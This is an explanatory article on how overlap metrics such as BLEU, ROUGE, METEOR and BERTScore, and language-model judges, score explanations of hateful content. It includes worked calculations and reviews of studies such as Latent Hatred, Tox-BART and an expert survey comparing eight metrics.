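# Can BLEU, ROUGE or a language model judge explanations of why content is harmful?

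## What is being scored and how the scores work

An explanation of harmful content is a short free-text account of why a post, meme or video is or is not harmful. It usually names the target and states what the content implies, because much hateful material doesn't make its point explicitly. Human moderators have long written these explanations. Moderation systems built on language models now also write them, and produce more than human raters could read, so researchers score them automatically.

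The older scores, BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR, are overlap metrics. They count the words that a generated explanation shares with a reference, which is an explanation a person wrote for the same content. BERTScore also needs a reference, but it matches words by the similarity of their vector representations instead of their spelling. The newer method uses a model judge, a language model prompted to grade an explanation or choose the better of two (often called "LLM-as-a-judge"). All of these scores stand in for human judgement, so their value depends on how well they agree with it.

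### Who reads the explanations

Some readers of these explanations are people whose posts a platform has just removed. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act entitles them to a statement of reasons, which must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible". *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) points out that no benchmark or guidance defines how specific that is. Earlier studies it reviews found that the free-text explanations in the Act's public database are often formulaic, and that nearly half of the platforms examined gave nothing meaningful beyond a compulsory category label. A participant in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) complained of TikTok notices that cite a violation of the Community Guidelines without naming the rule.

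*Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) tracked what Reddit users did after 11.8 million moderation events between 2021 and 2025. For routine violations, elaborate explanations were associated with less resistance, measured by how often moderators had to act against the same user again. For serious violations, they could backfire. The study is observational, and only 33 of the 480 interactions it tested remained significant after correction for multiple testing, so the effect of any particular wording is uncertain. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that a single score could rank explanations for every reader and offence.

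Moderators read explanations to decide faster. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) timed 25 professional moderators at Snapchat as they judged posts alone, with the policy rule at issue, and with the relevant words tagged by role, such as naming the target or making the dehumanising comparison. The policy rule changed the average time per post by only 0.02 seconds. The tags saved 1.34 seconds out of about 18, or 7.4%, with no loss of accuracy. The explanations came from an annotated dataset, because the best model at the time got the tagged structure right only about half the time. The experiment therefore measured how much good explanations could help, and it used tags, whereas most systems now write sentences.

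Developers and researchers also read explanations, to compare systems or to find out why one goes wrong. The content of these explanations depends on the prompt. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) prompted models that take both text and images to explain each decision in two to three sentences, with verbatim quotations from the policy. The models had to state only the justification and leave out their reasoning process and any alternatives they had considered.

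### Correctness, usefulness and faithfulness

An explanation written under that instruction can be right about the post and still give a developer very little information about the model. An explanation is correct if its claims about the post are true, such as which group the post targets and what it implies about them. It is useful if it helps its reader do something, such as a moderator work through a queue or a user decide whether to appeal. It is faithful if it describes how the model actually reached its decision.

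Suppose a classifier flags every post that contains the word "immigrants", and a text generator attached to it writes that a flagged post tells immigrants to leave. If the post does say that, the explanation is correct, and a moderator may well find it useful. But it is unfaithful, because the classifier reacted only to the word "immigrants" and would also have flagged a post welcoming them. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) notes more generally that an objectively correct explanation need not be faithful if the model reached the same conclusion in another way.

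The standard treatment of the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, is Jacovi and Goldberg's opinion paper *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). They argue that human ratings can only measure plausibility, because if raters understood the model well enough to check an explanation, nobody would need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't show that an explanation is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works.

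They also rule out human-written gold labels as evidence of faithfulness, because these labels record what people think the model should have done. That excludes every score that compares an explanation with a human reference. A model judge that reads only the post and the explanation cannot provide this evidence either. Researchers have tests of faithfulness, but according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these are proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary between tasks and models. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between plausibility and one measure of faithfulness. However, the sample was small by the paper's own account, and a correlation across models would not justify inferring one property from the other in a given case.

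An explanation can also be plausible but wrong, as a study of content moderation shows. In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, an early large language model, argue both that a tweet was hateful and that it was not, regardless of its label, and showed the arguments to crowdworkers. Arguments that a tweet was hateful raised the average hatefulness rating of non-hateful tweets from 3.16 to 3.64 on a five-point scale. Raters scored the soundness of these arguments at 3.49 out of 5 when the tweet was labeled non-hateful and 3.70 when it was labeled hateful, a small difference for a rating meant to catch bad reasoning. By the study's count, explanations led people to misclassify roughly 20% of tweets. But each round used new participants, and only three per tweet, so some of those judgments would probably have changed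 without any explanation. The shift in average ratings is stronger evidence.

Overlap metrics and model judges might therefore be able to measure correctness and qualities of the writing such as fluency. Testing usefulness requires giving people the text and a task, then measuring how well they do, as the Snapchat experiment did by timing them. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao, 2020) calls this extrinsic evaluation and considers it the most meaningful kind, but notes that it is expensive and that researchers do it less and less.

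### BLEU on a worked example

Take a post that implies, without quite saying it, that immigrants should go. A human annotator has written this reference:

- Reference: "the post says immigrants do not belong in this country"

Two systems produce candidates, the generated explanations to be scored:

- Candidate A: "the post says immigrants do belong in this country"
- Candidate B: "it tells foreigners to leave because they are unwelcome here"

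A has the meaning backwards. B is right.

BLEU dates from 2002 and comes from machine translation. It works on n-grams, runs of n consecutive words, and its basic quantity is precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference:

pₙ = matched n-grams ÷ all n-grams in the candidate

The count of matches is "clipped", which means that each n-gram in the reference can match at most once. Without clipping, the candidate "immigrants immigrants immigrants" would have perfect single-word precision against the reference above. With it, the precision is 1/3. BLEU usually takes n from 1 to 4 and combines the four precisions by their geometric mean. A candidate could still get high precision by being very short and safe, so a brevity penalty BP lowers the score of any candidate whose length c is below the reference length r:

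BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c > r, otherwise e^(1 − r/c)

The reference has ten words. Candidate A has nine, and all of them occur in the reference. The only n-grams in A that don't match are those that span the missing "not", such as "do belong".

| n | n-grams in A | Matched | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 0.714 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 0.500 |

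The product of the four precisions is 0.3125, and its fourth root is 0.748. The brevity penalty is e^(1 − 10/9), or 0.895. Multiplying 0.748 by 0.895 gives a BLEU of 0.67, a high score for an explanation that means the opposite of the truth. Candidate B shares no words with the reference, so its BLEU is 0.

Because BLEU uses a geometric mean, the whole score is zero if any of the four precisions is zero. The candidate "the post tells immigrants to leave this country" is a good explanation and shares five words with the reference but no three-word sequence, so its BLEU is also 0. *METEOR* (Banerjee and Lavie, 2005) gives this as a reason why BLEU can be meaningless for single sentences, and adds that BLEU's designers meant it for totals over a whole test set. Researchers who want sentence scores use smoothed variants, which replace the zeros with small values. Explanations are often one sentence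 long, so the choice of variant can matter a good deal.

### ROUGE

ROUGE comes from the evaluation of summaries, where leaving something out is the main worry, and it turns BLEU's fraction around. Lin, in *ROUGE*, defines ROUGE-N as recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that the candidate covers:

ROUGE-N = matched n-grams ÷ all n-grams in the reference

For candidate A, ROUGE-1 is 9/10, or 0.90. Many later papers use the same name for F1, the harmonic mean 2PR ÷ (P + R) of precision P and recall R. For A this is 2 × 1.0 × 0.9 ÷ 1.9, or 0.95. If a paper reports only "ROUGE-1", readers can't tell whether it means recall or F1. The two scores differ more when candidates are much longer than references, as explanations from recent language models tend to be.

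ROUGE-L does without fixed n-grams. It uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference of m words and a candidate of n words:

R = LCS ÷ m

P = LCS ÷ n

ROUGE-L = (1 + β²)RP ÷ (R + β²P)

The weight β sets how much recall counts. With β = 1, the formula is ordinary F1. Lin built the package for summarisation contests, which used a β so high that only recall affected the score. All nine words of A appear in the reference in order, so the LCS is 9, recall is 0.9, precision is 1, and the F1 version of ROUGE-L is again 0.95. B gets 0 on every version.

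Sensitivity to word order helps in some cases. Lin compares the reference "police killed the gunman" with two candidates, "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Each shares one two-word run with the reference, so ROUGE-2 gives them the same score. ROUGE-L gives 0.75 to the first and 0.5 to the second, which reverses the roles. The reversal in candidate A, however, does not change the word order.

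### How both failures arise

Kané, Kocyigit and colleagues (2019), in the short paper *Towards Neural Similarity Evaluators*, name both problems in general terms: BLEU and ROUGE can give high scores to texts with opposite meanings and low scores to texts with the same meaning. The immigrant example shows why no cut-off repairs this. Change one word of the reference so that it reads "the post claims immigrants do not belong in this country". The meaning is untouched. Nine of ten words match in each direction, so the ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.90, which is lower than the 0.95 of the candidate that reverses the meaning. Any threshold that lets the harmless edit through lets the reversal through too. (BLEU does put the harmless edit ahead, at 0.71 against 0.67, hardly a margin to rely on.)

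An overlap metric weighs each word by its share of the text, so "not" counts as just one word in a ten-word sentence, even though it reverses the meaning. Explanations of harmful content are full of such words. A single short word, in a sentence otherwise identical to the reference, may determine whether a post is described as mocking a stereotype or endorsing it, or whether a group is described as the target or the speaker.

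Additional references can raise the scores of correct paraphrases. Lin scores a candidate against each reference separately and keeps the best result, so candidate B would have scored well if a second annotator had written something close to it. But adding references can never lower that best score, so candidate A, which reverses the meaning but is worded much like one reference, would still score high. References also cost money, and an explanation leaves its writer far more freedom than a translation does, so even several annotators may not come near the wording a model produces. Much of this work takes its references from datasets such as Latent Hatred, which pairs posts with written statements of what they imply.

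Kané and colleagues tested how closely overlap scores match human judgements of similarity, using sentence pairs from a standard benchmark. ROUGE correlated with the human ratings at 0.47 and BLEU at 0.31, both low. A neural model reached 0.92, but they had trained it on the same benchmark, which inflates that figure.

### METEOR and BERTScore

METEOR matches words more loosely, pairing words of the candidate with words of the reference in stages: first identical words, then words with the same stem ("computers" with "computer"), then synonyms from a dictionary. It then computes precision and recall from these pairs and takes a weighted mean in which recall counts nine times as much as precision. Finally, it applies a penalty for disorder, which is smaller when fewer unbroken stretches are needed to cover the matched words and can remove at most half the score. Banerjee and Lavie designed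 each step to address a specific weakness of BLEU, including its lack of recall.

Candidate A has a weighted mean of 0.909. METEOR reduces this by about half a percent because the matched words form two stretches, one on each side of the missing "not", so A scores 0.90. Candidate B's score depends on the synonym dictionary. If the dictionary matches only "tells" with "says", B scores 0.05. If it also matches "foreigners" with "immigrants", B scores 0.19. METEOR therefore gives the correct paraphrase a little credit but still scores the reversed meaning much higher.

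BERTScore compares words by vectors instead of spelling. A neural network, BERT or one of its relatives, turns each word (strictly, each word or fragment of a word) into a vector that depends on the sentence around it. BERTScore then pairs each word of the reference with the most similar word of the candidate, measuring similarity by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The average of these best similarities is the recall. Repeating the procedure from the candidate's words gives the precision, and F1 combines the two. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, illustrate the advantage with the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU and METEOR both score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", though only the latter means the same thing as the reference. The vectors for "foreign" and "imported" are close together, so BERTScore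 can credit the match.

This should help candidate B, but it does much less to correct candidate A's score, because BERTScore averages over words. Suppose nine of the ten reference words find a near-perfect match and "not" finds a poor one with similarity 0.5. Recall is still about 0.95. Dropping "not" also shifts the vectors of the words around it, so the actual score would be somewhat lower, but the method doesn't treat a lost negation as a reversal of meaning. Raw BERTScores also tend to fall in a narrow range, so one that looks high may be ordinary. Zhang and colleagues offer a rescaling in which random pairs of sentences score about zero. Rescaling doesn't change any rankings, but raw and rescaled scores are not comparable.

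None of the four metrics was built to score explanations. Their designers checked them against human judgement on translations, summaries and image captions, where the source determines most of what a good text has to say.

### What a model judge is asked to do

A model judge can in principle avoid both failures, since a competent reader of English can see that A contradicts the reference and B agrees with it. The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) lists other problems with model judges, including sensitivity to the wording of the prompt and a bias towards longer answers. "Judge" also refers to several different procedures, and results for one do not necessarily apply to the others.

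A judge may score one explanation at a time, say from 1 to 5, or see two and say which is better. Celikyilmaz and colleagues report that human raters can be inconsistent when they rate texts in isolation, and that comparisons sometimes produce better agreement between raters. But comparisons don't show absolute quality, because the better of two explanations may still be wrong. The number of comparisons also grows quickly as systems are added, and ten systems make 45 pairs for every post.

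A judge may also work with or without a reference. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* used OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade explanations on six aspects, including clarity and sufficiency, with human-written explanations as references. Without a reference, a judge has to infer what the post implies. That may be the hardest part of the task when the post uses coded language or an in-group joke, and a judge that misreads the post will mark down a correct explanation. With a reference, the judge doesn't have to infer the meaning alone, but annotators miss things, and an explanation may lose marks for including points the reference omits.

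A rubric is the written criteria and scale that a judge is told to apply. Without one, the prompt just asks how good the explanation is. Rubrics range from a yes-or-no check that the text meets every criterion to several sentences of description for each score. Silva and colleagues describe short, long and true-or-false versions for "meta-judges", models that grade the verdicts of other judges. The wording matters because a single score can combine criteria that conflict. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) includes a five-point scale for explanations of why a post is reportable, with the top score for a text that is "comprehensive, persuasive, legally sound". The GPT-3 experiment suggests that an explanation could be persuasive but unsound. A human or model rater would then have to decide, without guidance from the rubric, which criterion counts for more.

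These three choices are independent, so they give eight basic formats, and the choice of model and prompt adds further variation. A reward model is similar to the single-score judge. It is trained on human preferences to give a text a numerical score, and it usually takes no written instructions.

### Measuring agreement with people

To test a score, researchers collect human ratings of the same explanations and compute a correlation. The usual one in this field is Spearman's rank correlation. It discards the scores themselves, keeps only the order, and runs from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same order). If d is the difference between an explanation's rank on one list and its rank on the other, and there are n explanations with no ties, then:

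ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n(n² − 1))

If people rank five explanations 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and a metric ranks the same five 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, four of the ranks are off by one, the sum of d² is 4, and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Because only the order counts, a judge that gives everything a 4 or above can still have a high Spearman correlation. Such a judge is useful for choosing among explanations, but not for deciding whether any of them is good enough. Some of the older studies instead use Pearson's correlation, which measures how close the scores themselves come to a straight line.

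The human ratings need a check of their own. Inter-annotator agreement is how far raters agree beyond what chance would produce. With two raters, Cohen's kappa is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

and the correction for chance can be severe. Suppose two people each call 90 of 100 explanations acceptable, and give the same verdict on 86 of them. That sounds impressive. But two people who said "acceptable" at random 90% of the time would agree on 82 of the 100 anyway (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), so κ is 0.04 ÷ 0.18, or 0.22. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it allows some disagreements to weigh more than others, so that on a five-point scale a 4 against a 5 can count for less than a 1 against a 5.

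Human raters usually agree little when they judge generated text, according to Celikyilmaz and colleagues, who also cite a review in which only 18% of 135 papers reported any agreement analysis. Where the human ratings are mostly noise, a metric's weak correlation with them is little evidence that the metric is bad, and a small lead over another metric is little evidence that it is better.

One more distinction decides what a correlation is good for. Item-level agreement is how well a score matches human judgement on single explanations. System-level agreement is how well it puts whole systems in the order that people would, after averaging over all their explanations. Here is a small invented case, with three systems that each explain the same three posts:

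| System | Human ratings | Mean | Metric scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5, 4, 3 | 4 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Y | 4, 3, 2 | 3 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Z | 3, 2, 1 | 2 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.4 |

Human ratings and metric scores both have the highest mean for X, then Y, then Z, so the system-level correlation is 1. Within each system, the metric ranks the explanations in the reverse of the human order, so the item-level correlation is −1. Pooling all nine explanations into one list gives a correlation of 0. All three results come from the same eighteen scores, so a paper that reports "correlation with human judgement" needs to specify which one it computed.

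Real cases are less extreme, but the gap can be wide. Banerjee and Lavie tested METEOR on 920 sentences translated from Chinese by seven systems. Its Pearson correlation with human ratings was 0.964 when they compared systems, though seven is a small sample, and 0.331 when they compared single translations within each system and averaged the results. Averaging scores over hundreds of sentences cancels most of the errors a metric makes on each one. The higher figure is therefore relevant to a researcher who wants to know which of several models explains best, but not to a platform that wants to catch a wrong explanation before it reaches the user.

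## Latent Hatred: scoring implied meanings by word overlap

Researchers who trained the first models to explain hateful posts took their scores from neighbouring fields. Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019), in *Social Bias Frames*, built the Social Bias Inference Corpus, about 45,000 posts from Reddit, Twitter and extremist sites. Three crowdworkers read each post. Those who thought it referred to a social group named the group and wrote two to four short statements of the stereotype it implied, in patterns such as "women are" plus an adjective. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT and GPT-2, early language models from OpenAI, to write the same things. (Fine-tuning is further training on examples of one task.)

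Latent Hatred scored the output with ROUGE-L, a distance between word vectors, and BLEU-2, which matches sequences of at most two words, following earlier work on generating commonsense inferences. GPT-2 reached a BLEU of about 52 for implied statements, on the 0-to-100 scale these papers use. The metrics could disagree sharply, even on the easier task of naming the targeted group. When the researchers sampled GPT-2's words at random instead of always taking the most likely one, BLEU for group names rose from 74.2 to 83.2, but ROUGE-L fell from 64.6 to 33.7.

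Sap and colleagues knew that small differences in such scores sometimes correlate only weakly with human judgement, so they also read a selection of outputs. The model tended to write a familiar stereotype about the group whether or not the post implied it. It did best when the post contained much of the wording of the implied meaning.

### The data and the task

For *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) looked for posts that express hatred in coded or indirect ways. They collected 4.7 million tweets that American hate groups and their followers posted between 2015 and 2017, then removed those that contained listed slurs or that a classifier marked as offensive. Crowdworkers sorted a sample of the rest into explicit hate, implicit hate and neither.

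Three trained research assistants divided the implicit tweets into six categories, such as irony, threats and white grievance (presenting the majority as the real victim of racism). Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61 early on and 0.55 halfway through. Some categories were small, so the team added more tweets and some posts from older collections, including the Social Bias Inference Corpus. The final set has 6,346 implicitly hateful posts.

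For each of these, two annotators separately wrote down the target group and the implied statement. They were told to use simple phrases such as "GROUP are" or "GROUP commit" and not to copy from the post. These statements are the references. Later studies, including an expert survey and a test of ChatGPT as a rater, reused them.

ElSherief and colleagues fine-tuned GPT and GPT-2 on three quarters of the posts and tested them on an eighth. Each training example was a post followed by its target and its implied statement. At test time, the models received only the post and generated the target and implied statement. The researchers tried three ways of choosing words: greedy search, which takes the most likely next word each time; beam search, which keeps several partial sentences and picks the most likely whole; and nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the more likely words.

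Latent Hatred uses BLEU and ROUGE-L because both were already widely used for translation and summarisation. It includes no human ratings of the output.

### Average and maximum over two references

With two references per post, there are two ways to report a score. One is to compare the output with each reference and take the average. The other is to keep only the better result. ElSherief and colleagues reported both. GPT-2 with beam search did best:

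| GPT-2 with beam search | BLEU, average | BLEU, maximum | ROUGE-L, average | ROUGE-L, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target group | 61.3 | 83.9 | 59.6 | 81.8 |
| Implied statement | 58.9 | 75.3 | 48.3 | 65.9 |

The headline figures of 83.9 for target groups and 75.3 for implied statements are therefore maxima. If the researchers scored each post separately, we can also calculate the score against the less similar reference, because the average lies halfway between the two scores. This gives 2 × 58.9 − 75.3, or 42.5, for implied statements and 38.7 for target groups. The same output then loses more than 30 points when a different annotator supplies the reference. Much of that loss probably comes from differences in wording, since one annotator may write "Mexicans" and another "Mexican people", which name the same group but have no word in common.

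In one example from the Social Bias Inference Corpus, a post insulted liberals and accused them of telling nothing but lies. The annotators' statements were "liberals are incompetent", "liberals are stupid" and "liberals only speak lies", and the model wrote "liberals are stupid". Its BLEU-2 against the three references is 58, 100 and 0, so the maximum is 100 and the average 53. Taking the maximum is fair when annotators have phrased one idea in several ways, because matching any one reference is then enough. Here the annotators noticed different things, and the output gets full marks even though it leaves out the accusation of lying. Taking the average is too harsh, since no short sentence can resemble all three references.

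The choice made no difference to the ranking of systems in Latent Hatred. For implied statements, all four scores put the six combinations of model and search method in the same order. The choice did matter in a later paper, *Distilling Implied Bias from Hate Speech for Counter Narrative Selection* (Akazawa, Tekiroğlu and Guerini, 2023), which merged and filtered the two datasets and reported results separately for posts with one reference and posts with several. With greedy search, the language model T5 had a higher BLEU-2 than GPT-2 on posts with one reference (20.0 against 18.2) but a lower one on posts with several (48.2 against 49.9).

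For every model, scores were usually more than twice as high on the posts with several references. BART, the strongest model, scored 51.1 on those posts and 23.1 on the others. Some of the gap may come from differences between the two sets of posts, but a generic stereotype also has more chances to match when there are more references.

### Which BLEU gives 83.9

A BLEU of 83.9 would be extraordinarily high in translation. ElSherief and colleagues do not state how long the word sequences were or whether they used smoothing. The code might have shown both, but the dataset's public repository, SALT-NLP's *Implicit Hate Speech*, contains only a description, a licence and a picture.

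The researchers can't have scored target groups with the ordinary four-word BLEU, computed post by post without smoothing. An output of "muslims" that matches its reference exactly contains no two-word sequence, so it would score zero or have no score at all. They must have used shorter sequences, smoothing, totals over the whole test set, or a rule that skips the missing lengths. BLEU-2 is most likely, since they followed Sap and colleagues in much else.

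Short references in a fixed pattern also make high scores easy to get. Akazawa and colleagues found an average length of 5.41 tokens (words or pieces of words) in their merged data, so they used one-word and two-word BLEU. If the reference is "immigrants are lazy" and a model writes "immigrants are greedy", two of the three words and one of the two word pairs match. BLEU-2 is then the square root of 2/3 × 1/2, or about 58 out of 100. That is about GPT-2's average for implied statements, even though the model in this example matched only the group and the word "are" and gave the wrong stereotype.

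The maximum BLEU of 75.3 cannot be compared with a BLEU from another paper, though that does not make it a mistake. In *Tox-BART*, Yadav, Masud and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 on Latent Hatred again and got a maximum BLEU of 30.94. They describe the dataset as having one annotation per post. With a single reference, the maximum and average are the same, so the fairer comparison is with the original average of 58.9, which is still almost double. Differences in training, data preparation and BLEU settings could all contribute, but the papers do not give enough detail to separate their effects.

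### Were the scores too pessimistic?

ElSherief and colleagues thought their results might be "overly pessimistic" because BLEU and ROUGE-L measure shared words, not shared meaning. To support this, they printed six outputs next to references and judged all six to be in line with the references despite the different wording. They described two of the outputs as paraphrasing the reference and the others as generalising it, extrapolating from it or stating its complement (the same idea from the other side).

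Three of the six share no two-word sequence with the printed reference, so BLEU-2 gives each of them zero, even though they differ in quality.

- One post told Mexicans that they move to other countries because they could not build their own. GPT-2 wrote that Mexican people do not build things, and the annotator had written that Mexicans are incompetent. ElSherief and colleagues call this a generalisation, though GPT-2's version is actually the narrower of the two and closer to the post. It deserves a high score.
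- Another post warned that white people would soon not be a majority anywhere. The annotator named minorities as the target and wrote that they want to take over the world. GPT-2 named white people as the target and wrote that they have been driven out of the country. As a complement this is defensible, but it repeats the poster's complaint and leaves out the people the poster blames.
- The last post wished for a man with a gun and told white people that "they" hate them. The annotator wrote that non-white people hate white people. GPT-2 again gave white people as the target and wrote that they are hated. ElSherief and colleagues count this as a paraphrase. A moderator who read only GPT-2's explanation could take the post for one that attacks white people.

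The warning holds for the first output. A low score is reasonable for the other two, although BLEU gives it only because the words differ. A fourth output, which the researchers call an extrapolation, replaced a specific claim that one group depends on another with a general claim of inferiority. The general claim would fit almost any racist post, a weakness that Sap and colleagues had already found when they read their own model's output.

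Six chosen examples can't establish whether the scores were too low overall, because that depends on how many low-scoring outputs are good. Akazawa and colleagues looked through outputs with little overlap and report that the cause was often different wording, not poor quality, but they give no count. They also found plain errors, including one where BART wrote a statement about women for a post about gay people. The scores may also be too high for outputs like "immigrants are greedy", which score mostly by matching the pattern. Nobody has measured which scoring error is larger in Latent Hatred.

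### Tox-BART: human ratings beside the automatic scores

By 2024 researchers were using gains in these scores to decide which methods worked. Sridhar and Yang had objected in *Explaining Toxic Text via Knowledge Enhanced Text Generation* that standard approaches produce "generic and repetitive explanations". Their system, MixGEN, gives BART extra knowledge, including facts from a knowledge graph (a database of statements about how concepts are related).

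Yadav and colleagues tested whether the relevance of those facts matters. On Latent Hatred, BART's BLEU score rose from 38.38 without added facts to 47.23 with the 20 most relevant facts, 47.40 with the 20 least relevant, and 48.34 with random ones. ROUGE-L and BERTScore showed the same pattern. Two annotators read a sample of the "most relevant" facts and found them nearly useless for explaining the posts. The nine-point gain therefore doesn't show that background knowledge helped the model understand the posts any better.

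Yadav and colleagues' own system, Tox-BART, gives the BART model labels describing a post's toxicity, such as "insult" or "threat". In a similarly puzzling result, reversing the "severely toxic" label raised BLEU on the Social Bias Inference Corpus from 64.89 to 74.64. They suspect that the label pushed the model towards more explicit explanations. They did not have people rate those outputs, so it is unclear whether the explanations improved.

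They did collect ratings for one comparison, between Tox-BART and GPT-3.5, a larger OpenAI model that they prompted without any fine-tuning. Twenty volunteers with a background in language technology or computational social science rated both systems' explanations of 17 posts from the Social Bias Inference Corpus, without knowing which system had written which. The automatic scores in the table come from the corpus's test set:

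| Measure | Tox-BART | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (maximum) | 64.89 | 37.45 |
| ROUGE-L | 63.83 | 15.36 |
| BERTScore | 64.52 | 90.10 |
| Fluency (1 to 5) | 4.52 | 4.17 |
| Coherence (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.74 |
| Specificity (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 3.27 |
| Similarity to the reference (1 to 5) | 3.47 | 2.78 |
| Correct target (0 to 1) | 0.78 | 0.49 |

The raters preferred Tox-BART on every measure. Tox-BART also scored higher on BLEU and ROUGE-L, but GPT-3.5 scored far higher on BERTScore. Yadav and colleagues attribute the BERTScore result to GPT-3.5's vagueness. GPT-3.5 would write that a post contained a racist stereotype about a group without saying what the stereotype was, and BERTScore gives credit for words that are only close in meaning to those in the reference.

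That is plausible, but the size of the reversal is suspicious. The fine-tuned systems' BERTScores ranged from 59 to 81 on the Social Bias Inference Corpus, but all fell within the usual narrow range on Latent Hatred, between 82 and 93. Blank texts may be responsible, since they give BERTScore no words to match, and Yadav and colleagues mention posts with no reference and cases where the model wrote nothing. On Latent Hatred, where nobody rated the explanations, GPT-3.5's BERTScore lead over the same version of Tox-BART shrinks to 90.06 against 89.47, and Tox-BART still scores higher on BLEU and ROUGE-L.

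The evidence that overlap agrees with human judgement is also weaker than the table suggests. There were only two systems, so a metric that ranked them at random would be right half the time. The study reports no correlation for single explanations and no measure of how far the 20 raters agreed with each other. The raters also saw the reference and the correct target while they worked. The gap on the five-point scales was widest for similarity to the reference, which is close to what BLEU and ROUGE-L are meant to measure, so agreement there is unsurprising. Specificity could have been a more independent check, but raters read in the guidelines first that it does not cover correctness and then that it addresses "semantic correctness". Raters were never asked simply whether an explanation was right about the post.

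## An expert survey compared with eight similarity metrics

The volunteers in the Tox-BART study rated only two systems, too few to show whether any metric ranks systems as people do. *Is Explanation All You Need?* (Di Bonaventura, Siciliani and colleagues, 2024) covered more systems and correlated eight metrics with the judgement of 15 AI researchers. BERTScore agreed best with the researchers and BLEU worst. But the researchers rated how closely each explanation matched a reference, and in more than a third of cases they thought the reference itself was not a good explanation.

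### Systems, references and raters

The posts came from Latent Hatred (also called the Implicit Hate Corpus) and from HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab. HateXplain's annotators labeled posts as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that justified the label.

Four open models classified the posts and explained each classification: FLAN-Alpaca, FLAN-T5, mT0 and the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The researchers tried five learning strategies:

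- zero-shot prompting, which gives the model only an instruction
- few-shot prompting, which adds three worked examples
- knowledge-guided prompting, which adds background facts about things the post mentions, from sources such as Wikidata
- fine-tuning on the plain prompts
- fine-tuning on the knowledge-guided prompts

They fine-tuned only Llama 2. If they ran all four models with each of the three kinds of prompt, that makes 14 systems, though they do not state the number.

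Neither dataset contains full explanations, so Di Bonaventura and colleagues built the references from a template. For an abusive post in HateXplain, they wrote that the text "contains the following hateful words" and listed the highlighted words. For Latent Hatred, they introduced the annotator's implied statement in the same way. Every neutral post got the same reference, "The text does not contain abusive content."

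The 15 raters came from reading groups and interest groups in language technology and AI ethics. They had more expertise in AI than in abuse, and rated their knowledge of abusive language research at 2.47 out of 5 on average, between "advanced beginner" and "competent". None came from North America, but most posts in Latent Hatred come from American hate groups and their followers, so some of the coded language may have been unfamiliar to the raters.

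Each rater had an hour to get through as many of 70 sampled texts as possible. For each text, the rater first decided whether the reference was a good explanation. If it was, the rater scored three generated explanations from 1 to 3 on whether they meant the same thing as the reference. Agreement between raters was low but normal for this kind of rating, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38.

### The correlations

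Di Bonaventura and colleagues then ranked the systems by their expert scores and by each metric, and computed Spearman's correlation between the two rankings:

| Metric | Latent Hatred | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| METEOR | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| ROUGE | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| chrF+ | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| chrF | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| chrF++ | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| GBLEU | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| BLEU | 0.27 | 0.11 |

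GBLEU is a variant of BLEU that Google designed for single sentences. ChrF counts shared runs of characters instead of words, so "immigrant" partly matches "immigrants". Its two variants also count whole words.

The researchers conclude that the semantic metrics, BERTScore and METEOR, are closest to human judgement. They do rank highest in the table, but METEOR mostly matches words, with the help of a synonym dictionary. On HateXplain, ROUGE and all three versions of chrF also reached 0.81 or more, and they don't measure meaning at all. A better summary would be that BLEU did badly on both datasets and GBLEU on one, while the other overlap metrics did fairly well. This is probably because BLEU and GBLEU depend on longer runs of words. A HateXplain reference ends in a list of words, and an explanation can name all of them without reproducing any four-word sequence.

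The scores differed far more than the rankings. For FLAN-Alpaca with zero-shot prompting, BERTScore was over 70%, METEOR under 20%, ROUGE and chrF between 9% and 21%, and BLEU under 3%. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that the true score lies between BERTScore as an upper bound and BLEU as a lower one. For this system, that range is about 3% to 70%, which is too wide to be useful. Their suggestion also assumes that the metrics share one scale, though a raw BERTScore of 70% may be ordinary. Spearman's correlation depends only on the order of the scores, so BERTScore could be higher than the experts' scores and still correlate best with them.

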